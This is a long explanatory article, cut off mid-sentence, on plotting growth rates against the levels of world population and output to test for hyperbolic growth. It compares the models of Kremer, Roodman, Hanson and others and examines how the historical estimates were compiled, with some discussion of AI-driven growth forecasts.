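# Plotting Growth Rate Against Output Level to Test for Hyperbolic Growth

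## What the plot is and why people draw it

A growth-level plot shows the size of something on the horizontal axis and its growth rate at that size on the vertical axis. People have drawn it mainly for world population and gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Each point represents one date or period, but time shows only in the order of the points. People use the plot to test whether the growth rate rises with size. If it does, the points climb to the right. If size makes no difference, they scatter around a horizontal line.

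For most of recorded history the points climb, and few people dispute this. They disagree about whether the points follow one rising curve, with plagues, collapses and sudden jumps as noise around it, or rise in a few separate steps. The difference matters because extrapolating one rising curve can give ever faster growth and even a date at which output becomes infinite.

### Levels, growth rates and the exponent

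The level is the quantity's size at a given date, and the growth rate is its proportional change per year. Economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) lists a world population of 1,625 million for 1900 and growth of 0.83% a year in the period that followed, or about 13.5 million extra people a year at the start. The vertical axis shows the 0.83%, not the 13.5 million. For GWP, the growth rate is that of total output, which can rise with population even when income per person hardly changes.

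Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate whatever the level. At 2% a year a population doubles about every 35 years, and it does so whether it starts from a million or a billion. Hyperbolic growth follows a different rule:

growth rate = s × level^B, with B greater than zero

Here the constant s is the growth rate when the level is 1. B is the scale exponent, which means a 1% rise in the level goes with a B% rise in the growth rate. Doubling the level doubles the growth rate when B is 1 and multiplies it by about 1.41 when B is 0.5. When B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the level, so growth is exponential.

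Writers use the word "hyperbolic" in two senses, and so have argued about different claims. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy (B = 1). In the comments on the paper, David Roodman, who had fitted his own model to GWP, replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, because any positive B leads to infinity if projected forward. He is right about the mathematics, and the wider sense, which includes B = 1 as the proportional case, is more useful.

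### How the equation reaches infinity

In the proportional case, if today's level is 1 and growth is 2% a year, then s is 0.02. When something grows by a small percentage, its reciprocal shrinks by the same percentage, so 1/level shrinks at a rate of 0.02 × level per year. The amount it loses each year is therefore 0.02 × level × 1/level, which is 0.02 whatever the level. The reciprocal starts at 1, so it reaches zero after 50 years, and the level becomes infinite at that date, which is called the finite-time singularity.

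| Years from now | Level, B = 1 | Growth rate, B = 1 | Years left | Level at a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 25 | 1.65 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 12.5 | 2.12 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 6.25 | 2.40 |
| 46.875 | 16 | 32% | 3.125 | 2.55 |

Each doubling uses up half of the time that remains. For the first few years the two levels are almost the same.

The same trick works for any positive B if one follows level^(−B) in place of 1/level: it falls by s × B a year. That gives the general solution, which Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes as

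y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y is the level, y₀ the starting level and t the number of years since the start. The bracket reaches zero, and the level infinity, when t equals y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Since s × y₀^B is just today's growth rate, this simplifies to

years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 2% growth, that is again 50 years (1/0.02) if B = 1, and 100 years if B = 0.5. As B approaches zero, the date moves arbitrarily far into the future.

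Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anybody who works with such models does. People who use them think the equation may describe a long stretch of growth well, and better than an exponential would, but they expect some limit to end this pattern before the predicted date.

Ord also points out that a growth rate can keep rising with the level forever without producing a singularity. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the level, the level outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. Plotted against the level, this growth rate rises without limit, but more and more slowly. A rising plot is therefore evidence of acceleration, but inferring a singularity requires the further assumption that the growth rate follows a power of the level.

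### Why not plot size against time

Long-run growth is usually plotted as size against time, but the shape of that curve is nearly useless for telling exponential growth from hyperbolic growth. The gross world product (GWP) series in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and reaches about $74 trillion in 2019. On ordinary axes, it looks flat for most of its length and then rises almost straight up. Steady 2% growth produces a similar shape. Over 400 years it multiplies the starting level more than 2,700 times, and half of the total rise comes in the last 35 years, so the curve seems to take off near the end even though the growth rate is constant.

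On a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps represent tenfold increases, exponential growth is a straight line. Roodman's series bends well away from the best straight line through it, which is evidence against a constant growth rate. He then made the time axis logarithmic too, counting the years left until 2047, so that each tenfold drop in that number covers the same distance on the chart. The points now lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. But drawing this chart requires first assuming a date for the singularity, in this case 2047.

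A growth-level plot doesn't need such a date. Exponential growth puts every point at the same height. If the growth rate is proportional to the level, the points fall on a straight line through the origin. In the worked example above, growth is 2% at level 1, 4% at level 2 and 8% at level 4. If B is between 0 and 1, the curve rises and gradually flattens, and if B is above 1, it steepens. It is much easier to tell a flat line from a rising one by eye than to tell two hockey-stick curves apart.

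### From doomsday to world output

The equation is older than the plot. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* in November 1960. They began, as Roodman explains, from an odd feature of exponential growth, which is that it requires no interaction between people. If two populations each grow at 2%, the two together grow at 2%. Real people do interact. They compete for resources, which should slow growth as numbers rise, and they copy each other's inventions, which could speed it up. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate depend on a power of the population, and fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. They got

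population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

which makes B almost exactly 1. For 1960 the formula gives about 2.8 billion people, where Kremer's table has 3.0 billion. It also gives doubling times that collapse. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, sets them out: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, six months by the end of 2025.

The title of the 1960 paper gave the date of infinite population as Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite, and the date has now passed without that happening.

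Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had plotted population against the years left until doomsday. The opening chart of Kremer's 1993 paper instead plots the population growth rate against population in billions, using estimates that start a million years BC. His table gives 170 million people and growth of 0.056% a year for the year 1, and 3,019 million people and 2.0% for 1960. Population rose about 18-fold over that period and the growth rate about 36-fold, so growth was not exactly proportional to population, but it was far from constant. By 1980 population had risen further, but growth had slipped to 1.8%. Kremer judged the proportional rule "broadly consistent with the data" until this recent levelling off. He explained the rise in growth by a loop in which more people produce more ideas and better technology supports more people. He also noted that his equation would give infinite population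 in finite time if birth rates did not fall as incomes rose.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied the plot to world output instead of population in *Historical economic growth trends*, using GWP estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong. Its vertical axis shows doubling time instead of growth rate. Doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent, so the plot is flipped vertically and accelerating growth appears as a fall. AI Impacts found that when the economy doubled in size, the amount it added each year was multiplied by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, compared with 2 under exponential growth. The amount added is the growth rate times the level, so B is between 0.5 and 0.75. At 1% growth, the formula for the years left then gives 133 to 200 years, and AI Impacts estimates about 200.

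The blogger Scott Alexander also charted the doubling times of world output, in 2019. His horizontal axis was years before 2020, so his chart is not strictly a growth-level plot, but a version with the logarithm of output on that axis showed the same pattern. A year later, Roodman built a full statistical model of the relation, in which GWP growth depends on the level of GWP and on random shocks. The year 2047 on Roodman's stretched time axis is that model's median date for the singularity.

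### Why AI forecasters use it

A rising plot changes what counts as normal growth. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, points out that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and a forecast of 30% sounds absurd to anyone who looks only at that record. Over ten thousand years, though, the growth rate has itself risen many times over, which makes 3% look less like a fixed rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, weighed both records in judging whether GWP growth could pass 30% a year by 2100. The usual argument is that growth sped up while extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, and stopped speeding up when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that can do research would restore this feedback, because money can buy more of them. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel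 for another economic explosion. The argument has reached the general press. *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article from *The Economist*, introduces the idea of an AI growth explosion with figures for world growth: 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from then until 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and an average of 2.8% in the twentieth. Ord restates Kremer's finding and studies the same kind of equation for the capability of AI systems that help to build their successors. He is more cautious than most, since he finds that a singularity would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. The historical plot gives forecasters a precedent for rising growth rates, but it includes no AI, so the case that AI would raise them again needs other support.

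The rival reading, which the economist Robin Hanson modeled in 2000, is that the world has passed through a few separate growth regimes (before farming, farming, industry), each with its own typical growth rate. On this reading, the plot climbs only because the economy was both larger and growing faster in the later regimes. This is also compatible with forecasts of an AI takeoff. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* and Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* both leave room for another, still faster regime, though the Cold Takes post concedes that there is no strong reason to expect regime shifts to follow a pattern.

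## What each account of growth predicts on the plot

Each explanation of why populations and economies grow implies a shape for the plot. A rising curve and a staircase, for example, come from different explanations. Some very different explanations imply shapes that are easy to confuse, so it helps to work out the shapes before looking at the data.

On a growth-level plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the hyperbolic rule (growth rate = s × level^B) is a straight line with slope B. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, use this to classify population histories as hyperbolic if the line slopes and exponential if it is horizontal. If the line bends, its slope at any point, called the log-log slope, is a local value of B.

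### More people, more inventions

Kremer starts from the fact that the cost of inventing a new technology doesn't depend on how many people use it. If everyone has some chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The derivation has four steps.

1. With land fixed, output depends on technology A and population p: output = A × p^α, with α between 0 and 1. Each extra worker adds less than the one before, so income per person, A × p^(α−1), falls as population rises.
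2. Technology limits population. People multiply when income is above subsistence and die back when it is below (Malthusian adjustment), and the simple model assumes that this happens at once. Income therefore stays at subsistence, and population can grow only as fast as technology allows: growth of p = growth of A / (1−α).
3. Each person's chance of inventing something is the same however many other people there are, and inventions improve technology in percentage terms. So growth of A = g × p, where g is research productivity per person.
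4. Putting step 3 into step 2 gives growth of p = g × p / (1−α).

Because g and α are constants, the growth rate is proportional to population. The plot is a straight line through the origin, and B is 1. Kremer uses one third as a generous estimate of land's share of output, 1−α. With that share, 1% better technology supports 3% more people.

Only step 3 makes the line rise. Suppose technology improves by 0.1% a year regardless of how many people there are. Population then grows by 0.3% a year at every size, and the plot is horizontal. This is the null hypothesis in Kremer's statistical tests.

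Step 3 is also the easiest step to doubt. Perhaps researchers duplicate each other's work, or perhaps the easy inventions come first. Kremer therefore adopts a more general rule, most of which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

yearly addition to technology = g × p^ψ × A^φ

The exponent ψ is above 1 if people make each other more inventive and below 1 if they duplicate effort. The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps with the next invention. Dividing by A turns the left side into a growth rate, g × p^ψ × A^(φ−1). At subsistence, A is proportional to p^(1−α), so A can be replaced by population. This gives

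B = ψ − (1−φ)(1−α)

| Assumption | ψ | φ | 1−α | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Each invention adds a fixed amount to technology | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, with capital in the model and a smaller share for land | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Values matched to modern growth as well | 6/5 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Population has no effect on invention | 0 | 4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last row shows that the plot alone can't identify the mechanism. In this case technology growth depends only on the level of technology, and people contribute nothing to it, yet the growth rate of population is still exactly proportional to population. Kremer uses evidence from outside the plot to reject this case. If φ were 4, a doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such jump in its growth rate. He concludes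 that φ is at most 1, in which case a B of 1 requires ψ to be at least 1. The argument holds for the twentieth century. For earlier periods it assumes that φ has not changed much, and Kremer concedes that the time series can't exclude a value near 4 that later fell below 1. He finds that less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

The simple model also stops applying eventually, because real populations take time to respond to income and can grow only so fast. As technology speeds up, population falls behind and income per person slowly rises. Kremer's fuller model adds that richer people eventually have fewer children. Once g × p / (1−α) exceeds the fastest rate at which population ever grows, income per person starts rising quickly and population growth declines. On the plot, the points climb and then turn down while population is still increasing, so a downturn at the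 right-hand edge doesn't by itself contradict the mechanism that produced the climb.

### Why output can have a different exponent from population

In the simple model, income per person never changes, so output is proportional to population and both have the same exponent B. Suppose instead that income per person rises with population, so that output is proportional to population raised to a power k greater than 1. Output then grows k times as fast as population, but any given percentage rise in population also goes with a larger percentage rise in output. The exponent for output is therefore the exponent for population divided by k.

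Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, argue that k is about 2. They fitted the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of world output for the years 1 to 1973 with

output = C / (2005.56 − year)²

and noted that von Foerster could have used it to announce an economic doomsday for 23 July 2005. The growth rate of this curve is 2 divided by the years left. The years left are proportional to 1/√output, so the growth rate is proportional to √output, and B is 1/2. The general rule is that B is one over the power in the bottom line of the formula. Their population formula has the power 1, which makes B equal to 1.

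A small change to Kremer's second step explains the square. The population growth rate is now proportional to surplus per person, meaning income above the $440 a year (in 1990 dollars) that keeps population constant. If technology improved at a steady rate, surplus per person would settle at a steady level, which would be higher if the improvement were faster. But technology's growth rate is proportional to population, so surplus per person becomes roughly proportional to population too. Total surplus is surplus per person times population, so it is roughly proportional to population squared.

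But total output also includes subsistence, so it equals (440 + surplus) × population. In the year 1, the surplus was about $4 on Korotayev and Malkov's figures, so almost all output was subsistence, which grows exactly as fast as population. If the surplus is strictly proportional to population, the log-log slope for output starts near 1, falls to 0.78 when the surplus reaches $440, and is about 0.58 when it reaches $2,500. The model therefore implies a line that bends gently toward a slope of 1/2, and the pure square formula fits only the later part. For the year 1, that formula gives an output of $4.3 billion, while Maddison's figure is $102.5 billion.

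The formula can miss by a factor of 24 and still account for 99.86% of the variation in output, because the fit minimizes squared errors in dollars and nearly all the output in the data comes from the twentieth century. A simple hyperbola with B equal to 1 accounts for 99.56% of the variation in the same data. These percentages can't settle which exponent is right, but the argument about surplus does give a clear reason to expect a lower B for output than for population.

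Both models treat the world as a single pool of ideas, so a cross-section of countries that trade ideas does not test the mechanism. Kremer points out that Belgium got rich by using technology from everywhere, so its growth should not depend on the number of Belgians. Critics have objected that Tasmania and Central Asia were hardly part of one system in the year 1. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most of the world's people lived in a connected belt of societies across North Africa and Eurasia, where ploughs, wheels and iron-working spread, and that this belt therefore dominates the world total.

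### When growth rises with the logarithm of the level

Kremer adapted his model from one Ronald Lee published in 1988, which has much the same feedback. In Lee's model, higher income speeds up population growth, a larger population speeds up technological progress, and better technology also reduces fertility. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new methods when their population strains the food supply. Kremer objects that, if so, rising incomes should have weakened the incentive to invent, but incomes and invention rose together for most of history.

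For the plot, the difference that counts is one of algebra. Roodman explains that Lee made growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. With technology moving in step with population, this reduces to the kind of rule that Ord gives as an example of acceleration without a singularity:

growth rate = a + b × ln(level)

Under this rule each doubling of the level adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. In Kremer's simple model each doubling multiplies it by two. Start both at 0.1% a year, and let Lee's rule add 0.1 percentage points per doubling:

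| Level | Growth rate, logarithmic rule | Years to next doubling | Growth rate, proportional rule | Years to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 480 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 281 | 0.2% | 250 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 199 | 0.4% | 125 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 155 | 0.8% | 62.5 |

Under the proportional rule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches 1,000 years, which is when the singularity occurs. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling times shrink more slowly, and their total grows without limit. Roodman calls the logarithmic rule's solutions double exponentials, meaning that the logarithm of the level grows exponentially.

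The logarithmic rule gives a flattening curve on ordinary axes, much like hyperbolic growth with B below 1. The curve becomes a straight line when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. When both axes are logarithmic, it bends and its slope falls steadily towards zero, but the bend may be hard to see over a limited range. In the example, growth rises from 0.1% to 0.5% as the level goes from 1 to 16, and a straight line between those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.58. Someone who fitted a power law to a noisy version of this history could report B = 0.58 and then compute a singularity date for a process that has no singularity. Kremer's switch from logarithms to powers restored the singularity, and that switch was as much a choice of functional form as a discovery about people.

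### Falling lines and lines with a floor

Biologists usually expect growth to slow as a population gets larger. In Pierre François Verhulst's nineteenth-century logistic model, the growth rate is r × (1 − population/capacity). The plot is a straight line that falls from r at tiny populations to zero at carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. Kremer's model behaves similarly if technology does not change, so it implies a falling stretch on the plot whenever population grows faster than technology.

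The line rises instead of falling if carrying capacity grows fast enough with the population. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues discuss an equation by Joel Cohen in which each extra person raises carrying capacity by c people. If the growth rate is proportional to the room left (capacity minus population), each new person changes the room by c − 1. With c below 1, people use up more room than they create, and the line falls as in the logistic model. With c exactly 1, the line is flat and growth is exponential, and with c above 1, the line rises. In this model, Malthusians and people who see every newcomer as a potential inventor disagree about whether c is greater than 1.

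Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses a rising line of this kind that doesn't pass through the origin. He calls it the "anti-Verhulst equation", since it is the logistic equation with one sign changed:

growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + population/N)

For the years from 10,000 BCE to 1700, he estimates T at 2,800 years and N at 390 million people. These values imply growth of at least 0.036% a year, even for a very small population, and twice that at 390 million. The log-log slope is population/(population + N), which is 0.09 at 39 million people and 0.5 at 390 million, and would be 0.91 at 3.9 billion.

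A single unbroken rule can give a plot that is nearly flat on the left and nearly proportional on the right. The plot bends where one of the rule's two terms overtakes the other, though this can look like one regime giving way to another. Yakovenko also needs a real break, so he fits a second line with new constants after about 1693. At the crossover, where the population is 580 million, his constants give growth of 0.09% a year on the old line and 0.39% on the new one. The plot jumps vertically there because the growth rate changes and the population doesn't.

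### A sequence of growth modes

In the regime reading, growth within each period doesn't depend on size at all. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, made this precise by writing world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials. Each term, or mode, always grows at its own constant rate. The slow ones begin large and the fast ones begin tiny, so that each in turn comes to dominate the total. He fitted four:

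| Mode | Doubling time | Growth rate | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 |

The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. This comparison somewhat favors the modes because they have eight free parameters (four starting sizes and four rates), while a hyperbola has at most three, and Hanson had 54 data points. The unnamed mode has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson says it seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum of modes allows.

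He therefore tried a second version with three modes and an adjustable way of combining them, output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the plain sum. As a increases, the change between modes becomes more abrupt, and at infinity the economy switches instantly to the larger mode. The fit gave doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, with an average error of 1.7%. The power a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes this difference to farming and hunting competing for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other.

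Prediction is a harder test than fit, and the record is mixed. From data up to 1900 only, the four-mode sum predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35 in the twentieth century, and it grew by a factor of 37. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, predicted a factor of 22. For the years after 2000, his constants imply that output doubles about every 15 years in the four-mode sum and about every 13 years in the three-mode version. Both are too fast, since output in Roodman's figures took from 2000 to 2019 to double.

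Read literally, the sum also has an odd implication. Roodman remarks that it puts the growth dynamics behind every economic revolution in place two million years ago. If the industrial mode is traced back from 1903, halving every 15 years, by 10,000 BCE it has shrunk by a factor of more than 10^230, which is too small to be any real economic activity. The mode must have begun at some point, and Hanson more reasonably suggests that a new mode can exist on a small scale well before it shows up in the totals. For instance, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

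Hanson also drew a growth-level plot and described its shape as "roughly stair-step". In one reading he offered, the economy's size affects only when it moves from one step, or growth regime, to the next. A new regime might be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size or density, or a larger economy might get more chances to find one. The growth rate within a regime would still be independent of the level of output. Rejecting a smooth hyperbola in favor of regimes therefore doesn't show that scale is irrelevant.

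The staircase can also be extended to the right. Hanson assumed that the next step would resemble earlier ones, and the three-mode version gave a doubling time of about two weeks, probably starting within a century. This forecast rests on three previous jumps, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to human hunting. A staircase whose steps keep getting quicker follows, on average, the same path as a ramp, and Roodman adds that if such jumps continued without end, output would reach infinity at a finite date here as well.

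### Two constant rates that look like a power law

How much can a sum of modes resemble hyperbolic growth? Two modes are enough to find out. Let the slow one grow at rate r₁, the fast one at r₂, and let w be the fast mode's share of total output. The yearly increase in output is the sum of the two increases, so dividing by the total gives

growth rate = (1 − w) × r₁ + w × r₂

The overall growth rate is the average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. The fast mode's share always rises, so the overall growth rate rises as output increases, even though neither mode speeds up.

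Take 100 units of output growing at 0.1% a year and 1 unit growing at 2%, both compounding continuously.

| Year | Total output | Fast mode's share | Growth rate | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 61 | 0.0% | 0.10% | 0.00 |
| 0 | 101 | 1.0% | 0.12% | 2.51 |
| 100 | 118 | 6.3% | 0.22% | 4.42 |
| 200 | 177 | 30.9% | 0.69% | 1.63 |
| 300 | 538 | 74.9% | 1.52% | 0.29 |
| 500 | 22,191 | 99.3% | 1.99% | 0.01 |

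Output rises about 366-fold between the first row and the last, and the growth rate rises about 20-fold. A straight line between those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.51. This is almost exactly Korotayev and Malkov's exponent for output, and close to the bottom of the 0.5 to 0.75 range that AI Impacts found in the historical data.

Yet size has no effect on growth in this economy. If both modes are doubled, so that they start at 200 units and 2 units in year 0, the growth rate at each date in the table stays the same and all the points move to the right. Under a hyperbolic rule, doubling the economy would have made it grow faster from then on. There has been only one run of the world economy, so nobody can perform this check on real data, and the end-to-end slope cannot replace it.

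The end-to-end slope also depends on the period covered. If the same history ends at year 300 instead of year 500, the slope is 1.25. The plateaus on either side of the change lower the average, and they lower it more when the data cover more of them.

The local slopes are more useful. For two modes the log-log slope is w(1−w)(r₂−r₁)² divided by the square of the growth rate. It is near zero when either mode has almost all of the output. Write r for the ratio of the fast rate to the slow one. The slope is then greatest when w is 1/(r+1), which is when both modes add the same amount of output each year, and the greatest value is

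peak log-log slope = (r − 1)² / 4r

In the example r is 20, so the slope peaks at 4.5, around year 85. A power law has the same slope everywhere, so a stretch much steeper than 1 with flat stretches on both sides would be good evidence for separate modes.

Such a stretch exists only if the faster mode grows more than about 5.8 times as fast as the slower one. Otherwise, the slope never exceeds 1. Applied to neighboring pairs of Hanson's four modes, the formula gives a peak slope of about 66 for the change from hunting to farming, which would look nearly vertical on the plot. It gives 3.2 for the change from farming to the unnamed mode, and only 0.53 for the last change, to industry. The regime reading therefore predicts the steepest slope for the period with the poorest data. For the last two centuries, where the data are best, a change between modes could look much like a hyperbola with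 B around one half.

### The shapes side by side

Each row gives the shape for a history without shocks or measurement error.

| Account | Shape on ordinary axes | Log-log slope | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves at a constant rate | Horizontal line | 0 | No |
| Inventions in proportion to people, simple model | Straight line through the origin | 1 | Yes |
| The same, with the general research rule | Rising curve that flattens if B is below 1 and steepens if B is above 1 | B throughout | Yes, if B is above 0 |
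| The same, with slow population response and falling birth rates | Climb, then decline | Positive, then negative | No |
| Surplus per person in proportion to population (plot of output) | Rising curve that flattens | Falls from 1 towards 1/2 | Yes |
| Growth rises with the logarithm of the level | Rising curve that flattens | Falls towards 0 | No |
| Logistic growth | Straight line falling to zero | Negative | No |
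| Constant plus a term proportional to the level | Rising straight line that starts above zero | Rises from 0 towards 1 | Yes |
| Sum of two exponential modes | Low plateau, climb, high plateau | Near 0, up to (r − 1)²/4r, then near 0 | No |

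## Choosing a series and checking how its numbers were made

Telling these shapes apart requires levels and growth rates from long before anyone measured world population or output. Few countries held a modern census before the nineteenth century. For earlier dates, compilers filled most of the gaps with imputed values, which come from a rule or an assumption instead of evidence for that date. Such a rule can by itself create a slope or a step in the plot.

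### Population, output or income per person

Population has the longest series, needs the fewest assumptions, and is the quantity Kremer's simple model describes. Its weakness is in recent data, where richer families have fewer children and population growth stops following technology. Total output doesn't have that problem, and most forecasters want to predict it. But an early output figure is a population figure multiplied by a guess at income per person, so it contains every error in the population figure plus the error in the guess.

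Roodman prefers output for a theoretical reason. Societies reinvest part of their output in whatever makes them productive, so it makes sense to use an equation in which output drives its own growth. The same equation suits population less well, because an equation for population alone leaves out the economy. It suits income per person least, because income per person is a ratio of two quantities, and a ratio can't be reinvested.

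Income per person also makes a poor horizontal axis. In Roodman's series it rises only from $400 in 10,000 BC to $541 in 1400, so more than eleven thousand years of points crowd into a narrow strip. The plot is more useful for recent centuries, where it looks quite flat. American income per person, for example, has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. The plot for total output can still rise, as it does in Kremer's simple model, where income per person doesn't change.

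For a test that covers thousands of years, population is the safer first choice. Output is also worth plotting, mainly from 1820 onward, where Maddison's estimates are much denser.

### Where the population numbers come from

Kremer combined three main sources. He used a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey for dates before 10,000 BC, McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for 10,000 BC to 1900, and United Nations figures for most dates from 1920.

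Deevey estimated population by multiplying an assumed density by an inhabited area. For 300,000 BC, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometer by 85 million square kilometers to get about a million people. Newer estimates are not necessarily better. Hanson preferred a newer estimate of half a million people for the period before 500,000 BC, but Roodman found that its stated area and density multiply to 9.65 million.

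McEvedy and Jones reached their 4 million for 10,000 BC in much the same way. They gave early humans a range of 68 million square kilometers, assumed that a quarter of it was habitable, and put one person on every ten square kilometers, for a total of 1.7 million. They set that density at a tenth of the gorilla's because, they argued, an animal that eats meat needs more land, and they checked it against the Aboriginal population of Australia. People later spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled their territory, and McEvedy and Jones attributed the rest of the increase to 4 million to better weather after the Ice Age.

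Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately come from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. A paragraph in McEvedy and Jones's closing overview fits that description. It gives growth in round numbers, which reappear in Kremer's table:

| Period | McEvedy and Jones's paragraph | Kremer's levels (millions) | Growth rate per year |
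|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BC | Gain of nearly 50% | 5 to 7 | 0.034% |
| 4000–3000 BC | Doubling | 7 to 14 | 0.069% |
| 3000–2000 BC | Doubling | 14 to 27 | 0.066% |
| 2000–1000 BC | Doubling | 27 to 50 | 0.062% |
| 1000–500 BC | Doubling in 500 years | 50 to 100 | 0.139% |

Doubling in 1,000 years is growth of 0.069% a year, and doubling in 500 years is 0.139%. On a growth-level plot, these five points form a short plateau with a step up on either side. Readers could take the plateau as evidence of separate growth regimes or the overall climb as evidence of one rising curve, but both interpretations would rest on the same few round numbers.

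The figures after 400 BC are sums of country estimates, which makes them sound more reliable than they are. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Jones filled in the countries. For Burma they had only a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they printed populations back to 400 BC. They gave 35% of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. In their figures, England gains 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700. Equal additions to a growing population mean a falling growth rate, so this practice tilts England's plot downward.

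Other long series offer little check, because most of them reuse McEvedy and Jones's numbers. Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500, as did HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modelers use. Newberry compared six population series in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and found HYDE essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones, apart from better figures for recent decades and some regional additions. Kremer reran his test on figures by Deevey, by the economist Colin Clark and by the demographer John Durand, and growth rose with population in all three. This is limited support, because Newberry reports that Durand graded most of Clark's estimates D, which means that they rest on assumed growth rates.

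### One figure that decides the early slope

HYDE gives rough uncertainty ranges, which Roodman quotes as 1% either way in 2000, 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC. Its compilers don't say how likely the true value is to fall within them. Taken literally, the last range includes a population of zero, so it is probably best read as "wrong by a factor of two or so". Roodman converted the ranges into weights, and his oldest observations count a third as much as modern ones.

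The figure for AD 1 matters most. McEvedy and Jones chose 170 million. Durand had quoted five other estimates, which average close to 300 million, and he judged the figure for AD 1000 to be about 300 million too. The effect on average growth is easy to calculate if we keep Kremer's populations for 10,000 BC (4 million), 1500 (425 million) and 1600 (545 million).

| Population in AD 1 | Growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth, AD 1 to 1500 | Growth, AD 1 to 1600 |
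|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.073% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0.054% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% | 0.037% |

Kremer uses the first row, with 1600 as the end date, as evidence that growth was rising long before the industrial revolution. If there were 300 million people in AD 1, growth was slower after that date than before it. An error of 36%, less than half of HYDE's range, is enough to remove the acceleration up to 1500. A commenter on Garfinkel's post made the same point using a 1.5-fold error, though he thought it removed only one of several pieces of evidence for continuous acceleration.

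The evidence that growth sped up with farming is much stronger. Kremer puts growth between 200,000 and 10,000 BC below 0.00073% a year. At 0.04% a year, population would have multiplied by more than 10^30 over that period, so no plausible error in the population levels could account for the difference between the two rates.

### Output numbers that contain the growth rate

Only one person, according to Roodman, had extended Maddison's output estimates back before AD 1. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher. One extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income. He took this as a sign that population growth depends on how far income exceeds subsistence, and ran the relation backwards to get incomes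 from Kremer's population growth rates. His table implies the rule

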